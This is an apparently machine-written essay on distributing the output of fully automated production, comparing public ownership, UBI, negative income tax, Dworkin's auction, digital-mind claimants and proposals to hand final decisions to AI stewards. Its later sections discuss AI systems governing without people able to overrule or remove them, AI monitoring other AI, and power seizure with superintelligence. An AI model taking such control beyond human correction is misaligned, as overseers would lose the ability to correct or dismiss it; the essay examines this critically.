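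The best reply is to divide the public's holdings. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes purpose trusts, which hold a company to serve a stated aim instead of enriching particular people. Different trusts could have different aims, so no single body would speak for the whole public. UBC divides control even further.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would tax the AI companies and have public institutions run competing AI models, which private companies would have to match to win business. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that is much less capable than the leading commercial ones but more transparent. By August they had gone further, arguing for conditional nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. An automated economy could have public factories on the same principle, although someone would still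 have to decide how many machines those factories got.

Concentrated power is also a problem with private owners, whom nobody can vote out. The objection that public ownership concentrates power is strongest against a state that owns everything, and much weaker against a public stake held alongside other owners.

### Whether voters could direct complex production

Millions of people can't vote on every screw, but they could decide what machines produce without doing so. Parliaments set health budgets without choosing scalpels, and shareholders elect directors without running the factory. Autonomous production would make this easier in one way, because machines would handle the methods and voters would only have to choose the aims.

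Choosing between conflicting aims is still difficult, and a single voter has little reason to study the question because one vote almost never changes the result. Small shareholders have the same problem, so this objection applies to UBC as much as to a public fund. Trammell and Ho suggest that a fund could use citizens' votes in their collective interest more easily than citizens could organise to do so themselves. Chapman's juries are another answer, since a few dozen citizens with time and access to the evidence can learn much more about a facility than a whole electorate can. Neither solution helps if the machines don't follow the decisions.

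Voting also serves unusual needs badly. Suppose nine of the ten people want wheat bread and the tenth can't eat wheat. A vote on what to bake may leave the tenth person with nothing, but with 10 units to spend, that person can order rice. This is a good reason to let people buy most goods for themselves, and to vote on how to divide the output, how much of it to reinvest, and what to provide that people can't buy separately, such as a clean river. Some socialists would replace purchases with a computer-made plan, but the planners would need another way to find out that the tenth person needs rice.

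If the public divides the output by vote, a majority could take all of it. In the ten-person economy, the six who began without machines could vote to share all 100 units among themselves, getting almost 17 each and leaving the other four with nothing. To prevent that, the ten would have to set some limits on the division that a majority could not change.

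## The view that a uniform rule should decide

The strictest limit on a majority would be a formula that set everyone's share in advance. The simplest uniform rule is an equal split. If the ten people agreed at the start that each would receive a tenth of the output every year, the six couldn't vote the other four out of an income, and the large owner couldn't keep 70 units.

### Why some people prefer a formula

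An official who sets each person's share can reward friends and punish critics. A uniform formula removes that discretion, and anyone can check the result. Under an equal split, if the machines make 100 units for ten people, a person who receives 9 knows that something has gone wrong. If an official had awarded the 9 units after considering everyone's circumstances, that person would have to show that the official judged badly, which is much harder.

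The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy afresh each time than by following a fixed rule. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build a dam there. Once people have built houses there anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, so the government builds the dam. People who foresee this ignore the announcement. Similarly, a government might promise that people who build machines can keep the output, then find it better to share the output once the machines exist. People who expected that would build fewer machines.

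This argument supports a fixed rule, but not necessarily an equal split. If the ten people split all output equally, someone who gives up 10 units to build ten machines raises yearly output by 1 unit and gets back a tenth of a unit a year. Everyone can rely on the rule, but it gives them almost no reason to build anything.

The wording of the formula matters too. If a storm destroys 400 of the machines, output falls from 100 units to 60. A promise of 10 units each can then no longer be kept, but a promise of a tenth of the output each still can, and everyone receives 6.

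### Cash, capital, computing power or needs

People who want equal shares disagree about what to share. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing as possible responses if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, but the company says it is "less certain about the right answers" in that case than for milder disruption.

Cash is the simplest choice, and UBI is the simplest way to share it. A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1962, pays only people whose income is below a set level, and gives them a fixed fraction of the shortfall. In the ten-person economy, the level could be 10 units and the fraction 30%:

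payment = 0.3 × (10 − income).

When the answer is negative, the person owes that amount in tax. Everyone ends up with the same income as under the earlier 30% tax with equal payments of 3 units (a UBI).

| | Income from machines | With UBI | With a negative income tax | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large owner | 70 | Pays 21, receives 3 | Pays 18 | 52 |
| Each small owner | 10 | Pays 3, receives 3 | Pays and receives nothing | 10 |
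| Each person without machines | 0 | Receives 3 | Receives 3 | 3 |

The negative income tax moves less money, 18 units instead of 30. But people without machines have to prove they are poor before they receive anything, whereas with UBI only taxpayers have to report their income. A mistake in the records is therefore more likely to leave a poor person without money under a negative income tax.

The evidence indicates that recipients generally use cash well, although some people doubt this and would rather hand out food or housing. Knight (2026), in *National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash transfers*, describes a review of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Unconditional cash had strong positive effects on ten of thirteen outcomes, including food security, school enrolment and psychological well-being. Recipients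 even worked more. But they lived in economies that needed workers, so the review offers little guidance on a payment that has to be someone's whole income for life.

A government could instead share out capital equally, as with UBC, but a single equal division wouldn't stay equal. Suppose each of the ten people starts with 100 machines. Nine consume everything they receive, while the tenth lives on 2 units a year and turns the rest into machines. After 26 years, the tenth person owns most of the machines. To prevent this, the government would have to keep taking machines from people who had consumed less in order to build them. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that any fixed pattern of ownership requires such continual interference. Sharing output every year avoids the seizures but leaves people with a weak incentive to build machines.

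Sam Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 that everyone could get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, to use, resell or donate to something like cancer research. Being able to resell the shares would make the scheme resemble a UBI whose value rises and falls with the price of computing. Without resale, people who need goods such as rice couldn't exchange their computing time for them.

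Altman's idea might still give people more influence than cash does. Computers would manage autonomous production, so people who jointly held most of the computing power could withhold it from projects they opposed. But they would need steel, land and factories to make anything themselves, and the company running the data centre could still cut off their access, so equal ownership of computing power wouldn't guarantee equal control of it.

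The last option is to make people equally well off by giving more to those who need more. This comes closest to what many people want from equality, but it requires a way to compare how well off different people are. It also rewards expensive tastes, since someone who is miserable without vintage wine would get more than someone who is happy with water.

### Dworkin's auction

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed an alternative in 1981 that lets people have different things without measuring how happy those things make them. Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and no prospect of early rescue. Dividing everything into identical bundles wouldn't work well, because some resources, such as milking cows, can't be divided. It might also be unfair to someone who hated what the bundles contained.

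The survivors hold an auction. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are useful only for bidding. An auctioneer proposes a price for every item and adjusts the prices until each item has exactly one buyer. Anyone can ask to split an item into smaller lots, and then the bidding starts again. When it ends, nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own, because anyone could have made the same bids. Dworkin called this condition the envy test.

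Scarce things cost more, so people who buy them must give up more of what others want. If nine of the ten people wanted the only plot of land by the sea, its price would rise until eight of them gave up, and those eight would have more clamshells left for everything else. The wine drinker could still buy wine, but would start with the same number of clamshells as everyone else.

In an automated economy, people could bid for time on the machines instead of cows and land. Ten people with equal numbers of clamshells would each direct about a tenth of production, measured at the auction's prices. This covers more of allocation than UBI does, because the bids also determine what the machines make. Computers could continuously run an auction of millions of goods, which would have been impractical on Dworkin's island. The organisers would need to keep bids private and prevent people from inventing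 extra bidders.

Dworkin didn't expect people to stay equal after the auction. Someone who worked hard or saved could end up with more, and he thought that was fair if everyone had had the same opportunity. He was more troubled by differences that come from luck, such as illness, and proposed a form of insurance to deal with them.

### Google DeepMind's comparison of policies

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures across situations ranging from a mild job-market shock to a "theoretical post-labour asymptote", which is close to autonomous production. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre and targeted industrial policy in support.

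The researchers call this a "least regret" strategy. In decision theory, a policy's regret is the difference between its result and that of the best policy for the situation that arises. A cautious government might choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The scores below are invented to show how this works.

| | Mild disruption | Full automation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
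| Wage subsidy | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| UBC | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The negative income tax is close to the best policy in both situations, though it is the best in neither. A real one might do well on such a test because its payments rise automatically when people lose their wages, so parliament doesn't have to guess how fast AI will advance. But if full automation were certain, UBC would be the best policy in this example, so a policy that suits a government unsure about the future isn't necessarily the best one for an economy that no longer needs workers.

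DeepMind compared the measures with what the paper's abstract calls an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". That phrase could describe two quite different procedures, which would deserve different kinds of trust.

In a simulation, software agents stand in for the people in an economy, and researchers observe how they respond to each policy. *The AI Economist* (2020) is an early example. Its agents learned by trial and error to earn income in a small artificial world, while another program learned to set their taxes. The experiment compared this program's tax schedule with a free market, a copy of US federal income tax and a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Every tax reduced total income compared with the free market, but the program's schedule reduced it least, even though it had the highest top rate. The result depends on how the artificial workers responded to taxes.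 Autonomous production would have no such workers, so a similar experiment would have to model how owners decide how many machines to build. Nobody has observed owners making that decision in a fully automated economy.

The other procedure uses several AI agents like a panel of experts. They read a description of each policy, score it, criticise one another's scores and combine the results. The panel can compare 24 policies quickly, and researchers can repeat the exercise with different assumptions. But if the agents run on the same model, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among independent experts. They may also favour the negative income tax because economists have written about it for 60 years, while much less has been written about UBC. AI judges can also be badly wrong about quality, as when they overrated one model's freelance work nearly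 threefold.

Both procedures could help find weaknesses in a policy, but neither they nor human experts can test the recommendation against a real post-labour economy.

The ranking also depends on what the researchers value. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in an essay also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies across scenarios on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability. These aims can conflict. A negative income tax is feasible because tax offices already collect income data, but it gives recipients no votes in the companies that own the machines. Trammell and Ho rank UBI near the bottom for the same reason. No evaluation method, automated or not, can settle how much control is worth giving up for a scheme that is easier to run. The essay's publisher, the DeepMind Institute, describes its pieces as "conversation starters" and says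 they don't represent Google's official view.

### Unequal needs

Equal shares can be unfair to people with greater needs. Suppose one of the ten people has kidney disease, and the treatment uses 5 of that person's 10 units. Each of the others has twice as much left for everything else.

Dworkin answers by asking what insurance people would have bought if they had all had the same money and the same chance of falling ill. In this example, each person has a one-in-ten chance of needing 5 units of treatment, so full cover costs 0.5 units. If all ten pay, the sick person gets treatment and everyone has 9.5 units left. A government could collect the 0.5 units from each person as a tax and pay for the treatment, which is roughly how public health insurance works.

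The insurance doesn't always cover the full cost. If treatment cost 60 units, everyone would have to give up 6 units for full cover and live on 4, and many people would buy less. Dworkin accepts that compensation should stop at about the level people would have chosen. But someone born with a disability never had the chance to buy insurance against it, so officials have to estimate what cover people like them would have wanted. An official who made high estimates for one condition and low ones for another would be using some of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

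A simpler reply is to combine equal cash with free services. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that societies already know how to deal with inequality and insecurity, and that productive technology makes the solutions easier to implement. The article's introduction points out that most Americans at any given time don't have a job, and that free education, guaranteed health care and unemployment benefits already help support people who aren't working. A rule such as "anyone with kidney disease gets treatment" is still uniform, because it applies to everyone. A doctor has to diagnose the disease, but someone who can only decide whether a patient is ill has much less power than an official who can set the patient's income.

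### What a rule for incomes leaves open

A rule that fixes what people receive leaves open what the machines should make. If incomes are equal, people's purchases can decide most of that, as in McAllester's case for UBI, though not the provision of shared goods such as a clean river. Purchases can't decide it if a single owner controls all the machines and refuses to make what people ask for.

A rule for how much to reinvest is harder to find. Suppose the ten people agree to turn a fifth of all output into machines each year and share the rest equally. They each start with 8 units instead of 10. Output grows by 2% a year, so their shares take 12 years to pass the 10 units they could have had all along. A child would gain from this rule, and an 85-year-old would probably lose. Everyone can be bound to reinvest a fifth, but people first have to choose that fraction over a tenth or a half, and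 their ages affect which they prefer.

If people each decided how much of their own income to reinvest, nobody would have to set a rate for everyone, but ownership would concentrate again. To keep shares equal, a society must either limit what savers can own or have an institution set that rate.

### Who writes and enforces the rule

Someone has to write the rule, and no formula can anticipate everything. Under a negative income tax, for example, someone must decide whether a house counts as income when a large owner's machines build it for the owner's own use. If it doesn't, the owner can take houses instead of money and pay less tax. Hart's point about contracts applies here too, and whoever decides what the rule leaves open has some of the power of an owner.

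The ten people could reduce this power by choosing a formula with fewer terms to interpret. An equal split of everything the machines make requires counting the output and the people, but not defining income. They could also make the rule hard to change, for example by requiring eight of the ten to agree. That would protect the four owners from the six, but it would also let any three people block a correction. An ordinary law offers less protection. Alaska's law set a formula for the dividend from its oil fund, but its politicians stopped following it in 2016.

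Software could make the payments automatically, so that no official had to approve them. In 2016, thousands of people put money into the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and was supposed to follow its code without managers. An attacker found a flaw in the code and diverted around $50 million. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to alter the blockchain's record to return the money. In this case, people were probably glad they had kept the power to override the rule, because software that nobody could change would have left the money with the attacker.

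In the ten-person economy, the person with the only password to the control software could ignore any rule. A rule can therefore protect people only if someone who supports it actually controls the machines, although it makes abuse easier to see.

### Who counts as a claimant

The size of an equal share depends on how many have a claim. In the ten-person economy each person gets 10 units, but if 90 machines also have a claim, each person gets 1. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explores what would happen if some machines had conscious experiences and desires, so that their interests mattered morally as people's do. The moral problem would remain even if courts never recognised such machines' claims.

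Digital minds could become numerous quickly, because copying software is much faster than raising a child. They might also need few resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a government paid everyone the same UBI, the payment could fall below what a person needs to survive while still being enough for a digital mind. Suppose a person needs 2 units a year and a digital mind needs 0.1. In the ten-person economy, an equal share would be too small for a person to live on once there were more than 40 digital minds.

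Distributing money according to how much each recipient would benefit could be even worse for people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human, so this rule would give most of the money to digital minds.

*Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that avoiding discrimination requires equal payments. A government could instead try to make everyone equally well off, giving people more because they cost more to keep alive. This would help at first, since keeping ten people and 90 digital minds alive would take only 29 of the 100 units and leave 71 to share. But with 800 digital minds, keeping everyone alive would take all 100 units, and one more mind would leave someone without enough. This approach accounts for the difference in costs but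 doesn't limit the number of claimants.

People could also create claimants and take their shares. If the large owner made the 90 digital minds and controlled their spending, that owner would receive 91 of the 100 units under a rule meant to make everyone equal. Identity checks could prevent this. The World project, which Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that each account belongs to a different human. But such a check would also exclude any digital minds that had interests of their own.

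Shulman and Bostrom are wary of favouring humans simply because they are human. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They acknowledge that countries already help their own citizens more than poorer foreigners, but warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other groups. A preference for one's own community wouldn't exclude every machine, because people might be closer to a digital assistant than to a distant stranger.

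In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) find it easier to defend limits on copying. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would probably restrict how many they made. Parents might have to set aside enough money to support each child, or get a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share a single vote with their duplicates. Applying the same limits to digital minds wouldn't single them out for being machines. Bostrom and Shulman also caution that simply applying current human norms to digital minds wouldn't always be appropriate.

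The vote-sharing rule could extend to income. Someone who made 90 copies would then share 10 units with them, or about 0.11 for each of the 91. The other nine people would lose nothing, and nobody could profit by making copies. But the copies would have barely enough to live on because of a decision they had no say in. Requiring the creator to deposit money before making copies would protect them better.

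Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They think digital minds could make the world so rich that even this share would leave people very well off. For the ten people to keep their 10 units each, the economy would have to make a million units a year instead of 100. Maintaining the division would be the harder task once digital minds greatly outnumbered people and could outvote them.

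The compromise fixes the shares of two groups, but someone must still decide which machines belong in the second group. That can't be determined by a formula that divides output equally among claimants. In the ten-person economy, whoever decided whether the 90 machines counted would also decide who received 90 of the 100 units.

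## The view that machines should decide on people's behalf

No formula can settle questions that its authors left open, such as which machines should count as claimants. A machine steward could, because it would decide the allocation by its own judgment of people's good. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sketched an arrangement of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI eventually to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system will no longer make sense. That system might give way to a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would distribute resources to people according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans". Their judgment would ultimately derive from human values.

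This is one of several possibilities in the essay. Another is a large universal basic income, though Amodei suspects it would be only a small part of the solution. People might also trade in Whuffie, a currency of reputation points from a Cory Doctorow novel, or stay economically useful in some way economists haven't foreseen. Amodei says all these ideas have many possible problems, and that nobody can know whether they make sense without a lot of experimentation.

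In the economy of AI systems, people would make none of the three decisions. The systems would settle what to make and how much to reinvest by trading with one another, and would decide what each person received. The word "reward" suggests that people would have to earn their share, perhaps by studying or looking after a neighbour. The six people without machines would be in much the same position as when the large owner paid them to sing, because their income would depend on whether the systems, rather than the owner, approved of what they did.

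### What judgment adds to a formula

A steward can respond to circumstances nobody thought to write down. Suppose again that one of the ten people has kidney disease and needs 5 units of treatment. A steward could give that person 14.5 units and the others 9.5 each, leaving everyone 9.5 units for other things. Dworkin's insurance gives the same result, but only after officials have estimated what cover people would have bought. The steward could skip that estimate and deal with a new disease or a flood when it came.

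Amodei thinks AI could offer a way out of the choice between rigid rules and human officials who might favour their friends. In his view, self-executing contracts on blockchains haven't transformed the law because ordinary code can't judge most disputes. He thinks AI might make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". He suggests that AI systems could work alongside judges rather than replace them, and that researchers could study how the systems learned and look inside them for hidden bias. He also imagines an AI that helps each person get everything the government legally owes them.

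Supporters of machine stewards can extend this reasoning to the whole state. Much of what a government does is provide services, such as paying pensions or inspecting buildings, and if machines did this better than officials, few people would miss the officials. This is a good argument for letting machines pay pensions but a less convincing one for letting them set their size, because old and young people want different things and there may be no correct answer for a cleverer machine to find.

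Using a steward also gives up the main benefit of a formula, which is that anyone can check the result. Under a steward, 9 units might be the right amount for someone, but so might 5 or 15. Because people can't check each decision, they have to judge a steward by its results over the years, which helps only if they can replace one that does badly.

### Alexander's five forms of handover

In his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander defends handover, the deliberate transfer of final decisions from people to AI systems. According to Parekh's *Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should replace humans as the rulers of Earth, even if that means overriding human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety disagrees with them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think those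 interests may be best served by having aligned AIs, which reliably pursue what is good for people, in positions of control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

Alexander names five forms of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, the Parliament of Angels, the Night Watchman and God. The names recall political and religious ideas that would leave the ten people with very different powers. Kemalism is the doctrine of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Army officers who saw themselves as the republic's guardians later removed several elected governments. An AI guardian like this would let the ten people vote on the output but step in if six of them voted to leave the other four with nothing.

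An AI president would presumably run the government. If the office worked like a human presidency, the ten people would keep their constitution and could vote the AI out. In a parliament of AIs, several systems would share decisions, so one faulty system couldn't decide alone, but people might have no seats.

Political philosophers call a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud a "night-watchman state". An AI that governed this way would leave the allocation to the owners of the machines, so the large owner would still receive 70 units and the six would still receive nothing. It would decide much less about the economy than an AI president, but it might be harder to remove because it would control the police. A steward that decides less is therefore not necessarily easier to dismiss.

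Under the last form, God, people decide only whether to hand over control. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". In the ten-person economy, such an AI might divide the 100 units equally. Or it might conclude that people would be happier with 60 units and a forest in place of some of the factories.

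The proposal depends heavily on the AI being fully aligned. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could determine that. People who wrongly judged an AI to be aligned would have trouble correcting the mistake, since they would already have given away the power to correct it.

### *AI 2040* and the shares of space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario meant mainly as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and humanity delays building it until 2040. The scenario's authors fear that without such a deal, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over.

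The scenario's epilogue gives everyone a ticket to a share of outer space. One reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* puts the share at a ten-billionth of the resources humanity could ever reach. People may do as they like with their share, within basic rules that forbid slavery and torture.

Even under this seemingly uniform rule, AI systems would decide a great deal. Under the scenario's plan for space, advanced AI might need to reflect seriously to work out exactly what the ban on torture covers, for example because someone has to define a bad experience. The machine that interpreted the ban would have some of an owner's power. One author says in the discussion that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that people should by then "mostly be handing off to the AIs". The same author concedes that building AIs with this ability may be very difficult,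 and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

The case for relying on AIs that reflect on morality is that obedient ones would repeat their owners' moral mistakes. Many people in the past saw nothing wrong with slavery, and obedient machines would have run plantations for them. A machine that could reason well about ethics might have objected. But people who couldn't follow its reasoning would have no way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake.

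Some participants in the discussion want AI to act on coherent extrapolated volition, an idea that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as far as their wishes agreed. A common objection is that someone who had thought for 1,000 years might have alien wishes. One participant therefore suggests that the AI ask what that future person would do to help their present self, and act only where many simulations give the same answer.

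Even with that change, the idea gives a steward an argument that nobody can test. Suppose a woman in the ten-person economy wants to consume all of her 10 units. The steward reinvests 2 of them on the grounds that she would have agreed if she had thought about it for longer. She can't disprove this, because the wiser version of her who agrees exists only in the steward's calculations.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raises another objection to *AI 2040*: some people in the epilogue buy up other people's galaxies, which turns wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property in space. Those who lose out would still be rich by 2026 standards. The reader who estimated the size of the shares doubts that so many people would sell, because all the money on Earth could buy only a small minority of the tickets. If that is right, the tickets would stay widely spread at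 first, but permanent rights would still make any later concentration very hard to undo.

### The argument from self-determination

Teslo objects to handing control to AI even if it goes well, because people would live in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it was still better than everyone dying. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

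John Stuart Mill raised a similar objection in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He strongly disagreed with the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He thought people with no part in their common affairs would have little reason to think about them and would grow passive. Amodei's essay partly answers this. He gets a lot out of swimming, video games and talking to friends, none of which has economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. This is persuasive about private life, but trying to cycle faster up a mountain doesn't give people the practice in settling disagreements with their neighbours that Mill thought they would lose.

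Another version of the argument is about dependence. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any moment. By the same reasoning, people under a generous steward would be unfree if they couldn't stop it from becoming less generous. This also counts against private ownership without redistribution, where six of the ten people depend on the goodwill of the other four. So the argument shows that people need some power of their own under either arrangement, but not that the present one is better than a steward.

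Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the blog Tracing Woodgrains, doubts that there is a single human will for a steward to serve. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills that compete for control. No settlement lets all of them win, he argues, so a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, as he does himself ("I do not consent").

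Reinvestment illustrates Zhou's point. An 85-year-old may want to reinvest nothing, while a parent of young children wants to reinvest a fifth of the output. If the ten people vote every year, whoever loses can try again, but if a permanent steward decides on a fifth, the 85-year-old has lost for good. A steward could avoid some of these conflicts by letting each person direct a separate share, as *AI 2040* does, but it would still have to choose for everyone how to use a shared river.

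It's unclear how many people agree with Zhou. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) cites a recent, unnamed poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-kept pets while AI did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions. The word "pets" probably put some people off, and a question about an AI that voters could dismiss might have produced a different result.

### The dispute of November 2026

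Support for handover is more common among people who work on AI. Parekh reports Teslo's rough estimate, based on conversations, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this outlook "the silent consensus" in an essay of that name. He told Axios that it is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people who hold it don't always think it's good. The consensus, if it exists, is therefore partly a prediction that handover will happen.

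On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people can safely give authority to superintelligent systems, will eventually do so, and in many cases should. Mills connected this view with Amodei's passage about AI systems distributing resources and with an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

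Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future" and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", he wrote, and society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

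People who follow the company disagree about the denial. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says the denial matches everything he knows of Amodei's public statements, and doubts that the 2023 slide went through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. One of them may be Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who, according to Parekh, said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". The passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* is weak evidence for Williams's view, because Amodei presented the idea as one possibility among several. His colleagues' views are better evidence about the company than about him.

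Politicians have also argued for human control. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Taken literally, his proposal would rule out Alexander's godlike AI, but it might allow an AI president whom voters could remove.

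### Finishing a task and governing

Amodei complained that the Axios report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports a lot of task automation, though he thinks it may need to slow down or stop in some cases, such as when AI helps build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision.

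A passenger who tells a driverless car to go to the station still chooses the destination, even though the car does the steering. Supporters of handover also use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that once statistics show machines are safer than people, refusing to give them control is irrational. But safety statistics compare ways of reaching the same destination, so they can't be used to decide whether to go to the station or the beach.

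The distinction between doing a task and governing is harder to apply in autonomous production, because machines would also do the managing. Making 1,000 tonnes of steel as cheaply as possible is a task, while deciding whether that steel goes into a hospital or a ship is part of governing. Running hospitals also sounds like a task, but a machine that runs them must decide which patient gets the last bed. If people delegated enough tasks of that size, machines would be making most of the allocation decisions even though nobody had voted to hand those decisions over.

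The difference between doing a task and governing may be whether people can change the machine's aim or give the job to something else. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates by their own judgment, and can change the law if they regret it. A machine that ran every hospital would still be doing a task if people kept that kind of control, while a machine that decided only one thing, such as how much to reinvest, would be governing if nobody could overrule it. In the 2024 passage, Amodei doesn't say whether people could overrule the AI systems that hand out rewards.

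### Whether critics have a stable alternative

Mowshowitz agrees that handover is deeply unwanted and not a good solution. But he says every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI leaders who reject handover have no other plan and hope somebody will work one out, perhaps with help from the AIs.

Competition is one reason why an alternative to letting machines decide might not last. Suppose two owners start with the same number of machines. One lets the machines decide everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other insists on reviewing their decisions and grows by 5%. After 24 years, the first owner has about three times as many machines as the second. A law that required both to review decisions would remove the advantage, but it would have to apply in every country where the first owner could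 build.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed keeping people in charge by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it would need a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. *AI 2040* describes an international agreement to slow down, but only as a way to reach superintelligence more safely.

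Other critics would give everyone an AI of their own. Parekh expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, instead of one or two running everything. These AIs would be more agents than stewards, since each would pursue what its user asked for. Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced this way, but that it won't happen by itself. He also warns that spreading powerful AI widely increases the risk of a catastrophe from competition. In the ten-person economy, ten personal AIs might bargain over the output on fairly equal terms if each had a tenth of the computing power, but the large owner would probably get a better deal if their AI had 70%.

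Mowshowitz's challenge is strong because none of these plans explains how to keep a faster competitor in check. But it doesn't make a handover legitimate. At most, it shows that people who build superintelligence should expect to lose control of the final decisions, which could equally be a reason not to build it. It also leaves open whether a handover would have to be permanent.

### Deciders whom people can't remove

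A revocable handover lets people take the decisions back, which matters most when they aren't sure the steward is good. Suppose each of the ten people gets 10 units a year when they decide for themselves. A good steward wastes less and raises each person's share to 12 units, while a bad one diverts most of the output to other purposes and leaves each person 2. Over 20 years, each person would receive the following totals.

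| | If the steward is good | If the steward is bad |
|---|---|---|
| People decide for themselves | 200 | 200 |
| Irrevocable handover | 240 | 40 |
| Revocable handover, with a bad steward dismissed after one year | 240 | 192 |

The irrevocable handover does better on average than the ten people deciding for themselves only if they are more than 80% sure that the steward is good. For the revocable one, 17% is enough. But a bad steward might hide its failures, and if people took ten years to notice, they would need to be 67% sure. Averages also understate the danger, because someone living on 2 units may starve, and a good steward elsewhere wouldn't make up for that.

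If the machine is fully aligned, as Alexander requires, the doubt disappears and the two handovers have the same result. But people would then have little reason to make the handover irrevocable, because they could simply choose to keep the machine. A good outcome can therefore justify letting a machine decide, but it is a much weaker justification for making the machine impossible to remove.

The best reason for making removal difficult is that people might misuse it. Six of the ten could dismiss a fair steward to take all 100 units for themselves, or one person could do so to seize power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous researcher nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate mixes gut feeling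 with a simple model, so the exact figure means little. But rulers with obedient superintelligent machines might be as hard to remove as any steward, and some people would reasonably prefer a good steward to such rulers.

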